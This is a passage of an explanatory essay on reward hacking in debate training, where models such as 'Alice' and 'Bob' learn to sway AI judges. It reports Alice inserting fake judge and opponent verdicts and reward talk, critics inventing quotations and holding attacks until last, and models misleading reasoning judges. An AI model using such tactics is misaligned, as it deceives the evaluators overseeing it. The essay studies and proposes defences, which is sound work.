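Bob objects in about 80 words that Alice restricted the rule to a non-zero first term but then applied it to every value of *y*, and that she contradicted herself by using it to reject the remaining case, where the first term is 0. The objection fails because multiplying 0 by any ratio cannot give 1, so that case is impossible whichever rule she uses. The judge reworks the algebra and rules for Alice.

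This critique has no padding, and its only visual emphasis is one italicized word. But Bob uses eight of its 80 words, including "wrong", "flawed" and "contradicting", to say that Alice is at fault. He also puts "separate consideration" in quotation marks, although Alice wrote only that she would consider the case separately.

The correct critique of the cubic equation, described earlier, looks much like the false one. It is nearly as long, opens with the claim that Alice is incorrect, and then introduces "the single, outcome-changing error", a phrase from Bob's prompt that the false critique also uses. A correction for length, formatting or negative wording would treat the two critiques almost alike, and the judge could tell them apart only by doing the mathematics.

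In the third printed critique, written for the weakened judge, Bob names no error but asks the judge to look carefully at how Alice differentiated a function. Kenton and colleagues call this a vague bluff, but one version of his prompt told him to do this when he could not find a mistake. Some of the rhetoric that looks learned may therefore come from following the prompt. Carro and colleagues asked for rhetoric directly, telling their untrained debaters to use "both logical reasoning and persuasive rhetoric".

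### A proposer who wrote the judge's part

When Alice trained without an opponent, she instead began to insert comments written as if by the judge or by Bob. These appeared in about 90% of cases by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all by 60%. She also wrote with unearned authority and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

In one sample, for example, nine letters arrive in order during the day, and a secretary always types the one on top of the pile. The secretary has typed the eighth letter before lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. Alice assumes that the ninth letter always arrives after lunch and that the secretary types it first. She gets 128, one order for each possible set of earlier letters still in the pile. But the secretary may have typed the ninth letter before lunch, or it may arrive after some of the others are done, so the right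 answer is 704.

More than half of Alice's text comes after she has reached 128. She writes comments as Bob, who took no part in this run, saying he found no flaws. She then writes an explanation for the judge that calls her logic clean, and ends with several lines about being rewarded. Her prompt had mentioned Bob, the judge and the reward.

The real judge accepted her answer. Its explanation repeats her argument and never mentions the imitation verdicts, so the argument alone may have been enough. Deleting the verdicts and rerunning the judge would show whether they affected the decision.

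In the debate runs, Alice's late solutions did not show this habit, though she still took shortcuts. Her solutions had no word limit in either set-up, so a length rule cannot explain the difference. An opponent who could attack the imitation may have discouraged it. The debate runs also trained her solutions more slowly, so the habit may have had too little time to develop.

### Critics who agreed first and attacked last

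Wells and colleagues trained critics with a reward that had no length term. These critics learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive terms, repeating that it was inadequate even when it was correct.

Some of those debates had four turns: a solution, a critique, a rebuttal and a final statement by the critic. The critic learned to say at first that the solution looked correct, then attack it in the final statement, when the proposer could no longer reply. The judge, a small Llama model, began rejecting many more correct solutions. A stronger judge did the same, but more gradually. Wells and colleagues attribute this mainly to the debate's rules, under which the critic always gains from a rejection and always speaks last.

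### What a style correction could detect

The next table compares these devices with two corrections, one for length alone and one that also counts headers, bold type and lists, as Chatbot Arena does.

| Device | Length correction | Length and formatting correction |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a claim many times | Yes | Yes |
| Bold type | No | Yes |
| Capital letters | No | Only if the trainer adds them |
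| Harsh or emphatic wording | No | No |
| Quibbles about the problem's wording | No | No |
| Invented quotations | No | No |
| A short claim that the judge agrees | No | No |
| Agreeing first and attacking last | No | No |

The first correction would adjust for the hundreds of extra words in the letters example, but it would barely affect Alice's imitation verdicts. In the runs with the weakened judge and no critic, she also wrote "The judge is convinced". At the invented rate of 0.4 log-odds per 100 words, the correction would subtract only 0.016 log-odds for those four words.

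Adding more features to the correction would help with some rhetorical devices but cause problems with others. Chen, Chiang and colleagues included emotional tone in their chatbot regression, and a trainer could do the same for debates. But an honest critic also needs negative wording to say that an answer is wrong, so penalizing it would have lowered Bob's reward for his correct critique of the cubic equation.

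Other devices need a check or a rule change instead of a regression. A program can test whether quoted words appear in Alice's solution and flag false quotations for the judge, much as Arnesen and colleagues did with quotations from stories. If both sides wrote their final statements at the same time, the critic could no longer hold back its attack until nobody can answer.

### Evidence from single models

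Two studies without debates show that other features of a model's text can also grow when it trains against an AI judge. In the first, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to answer medical and science questions. The reward was the weighted share of each question's criteria that a judge considered met. In the medical run with the stronger of two judges, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

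About 90% of the weight in these lists went to criteria for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% went to criteria for avoiding errors or other faults. Longer answers to the same question tended to meet more of the criteria for including something (a correlation of 0.53), but not more of the criteria for avoiding faults. Three stronger models then rated the answers from 1 to 7 without seeing the criteria. Completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63, while conciseness fell from 5.71 to 2.80 and factual correctness from 4.85 to 4.00.

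Answers lengthened more with the weaker judge. In the medical runs, they became 4.1 times as long, compared with 2.8 times as long with the stronger judge. In the science runs, the figures were 2.4 and 1.6. Each combination had only one run, so part of the difference could be chance.

The answers grew longer, and the share of disclaimer criteria they met rose from 26% to 60%, the largest increase of any category. Because a disclaimer can fit into one sentence, with a length penalty the model might have dropped facts and kept the disclaimers, but Mahmoud and colleagues did not test this.

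Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, give stronger evidence that a style correction can miss the main problem. They trained small models against judges that reason before deciding. Instead of answering well, the models learned to write text that misled AI judges, including judges that had played no part in setting their rewards. One of these models beat the baseline in more than 95% of comparisons on Arena-Hard. With style control, it still scored 91% on creative writing and 86% on difficult prompts, close to the best models on the list. Adding rules to a judge's instructions to counter the misleading text also failed.

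### Whether limits push persuasion elsewhere

In theory, a length limit should encourage other stylistic devices. Suppose that capital letters add 0.4 to Bob's log-odds of winning with some judge. If long critiques already win him 97% of debates, capitals raise this only to 98%. If a word limit brings him back to 50%, the same capitals raise it to 60%. The limit has made capitals about ten times as rewarding, although they still add the same 0.4 to his log-odds. Training methods that rescale rewards within each group of attempts would weaken this effect.

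The published observations do not fit well with the idea that tight length limits drove Bob to emphasis. If tight limits had this effect, the emphasis should have been most noticeable at 50 words, but Kenton and colleagues report it at 150. Wells and colleagues' critics became harsh with several times as much space, and Liu and colleagues' models learned to mislead their judges without a length penalty. The simpler explanation for all these cases is that training against a judge rewards whatever sways it, with or without a tight limit. However, Kenton and colleagues did only one run at each limit with the usual prompt, and a longer critique has more room for bold type.

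The main thing missing is a matched comparison. Kenton and colleagues do not report how often Bob used capitals or invented quotations in their preliminary runs without a word limit, and he may have used them just as much there. Alice's solo runs cannot serve as the comparison either, because she was writing solutions rather than critiques.

The readings are also weaker evidence than the accuracy figures. Kenton and colleagues describe their analysis as partially automated and do not say how often Bob used most of these devices. They chose the sample transcripts to illustrate particular behaviours, and none of the three printed critiques contains the bold type or capitals they describe. Wells and colleagues published debates on 20 randomly chosen questions, which is a fairer sample, but they chose by hand which stages of training to show.

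The best evidence that a length correction can shift a model's style still comes from Lamparth and colleagues' single-model experiment, in which expressed confidence rose. The experiment included a matched run without the length penalty.

### Counts that would settle the question

A trainer could test this by training several critics with a word limit and several without one, all from the same starting model and with the same judge. A third group could train without a limit on a length-corrected verdict, which might have different effects. At regular intervals, every critic would criticize the same fixed set of solutions, so that changes in Alice's writing could not affect the result. The trainer would then count capitals, bold type, false quotations and other devices in the critiques.

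The counts can point in opposite directions, as these invented figures show.

| | Before training | After training, no limit | After training, 100-word limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per critique | 100 | 800 | 100 |
| Words in capitals per critique | 0.2 | 8 | 3 |
| Words in capitals per 100 words | 0.2 | 1 | 3 |

Capitals become more common in both runs, so training encourages them even without a limit. The limit triples their density but cuts the number in each critique by more than half. To find out whether density or number matters more, the trainer could put the capitals into ordinary type and run the judge again. The limit has made the critic rely more on capitals to persuade if this change lowers the limited critic's log-odds more than the unlimited critic's (say, by 0.6 rather than 0.2), but not if it lowers both equally.

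The trainer should count style features separately for correct and incorrect solutions, because a critic has good reason to be blunt about a real error. It also helps to compare texts from different stages of training only when they address the same problem. Mahmoud and colleagues found that, within each question, answers that met more criteria contained more false claims. Pooling all the questions hid this link, because hard questions led to both more errors and fewer criteria met.

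Counting should continue until the end of training. In Liu and colleagues' main runs with reasoning judges, scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, probably because the models had discovered a trick that worked. A program can count capitals and check quotations, but people would have to identify quibbles and bluffs, ideally without knowing which critic wrote each text.
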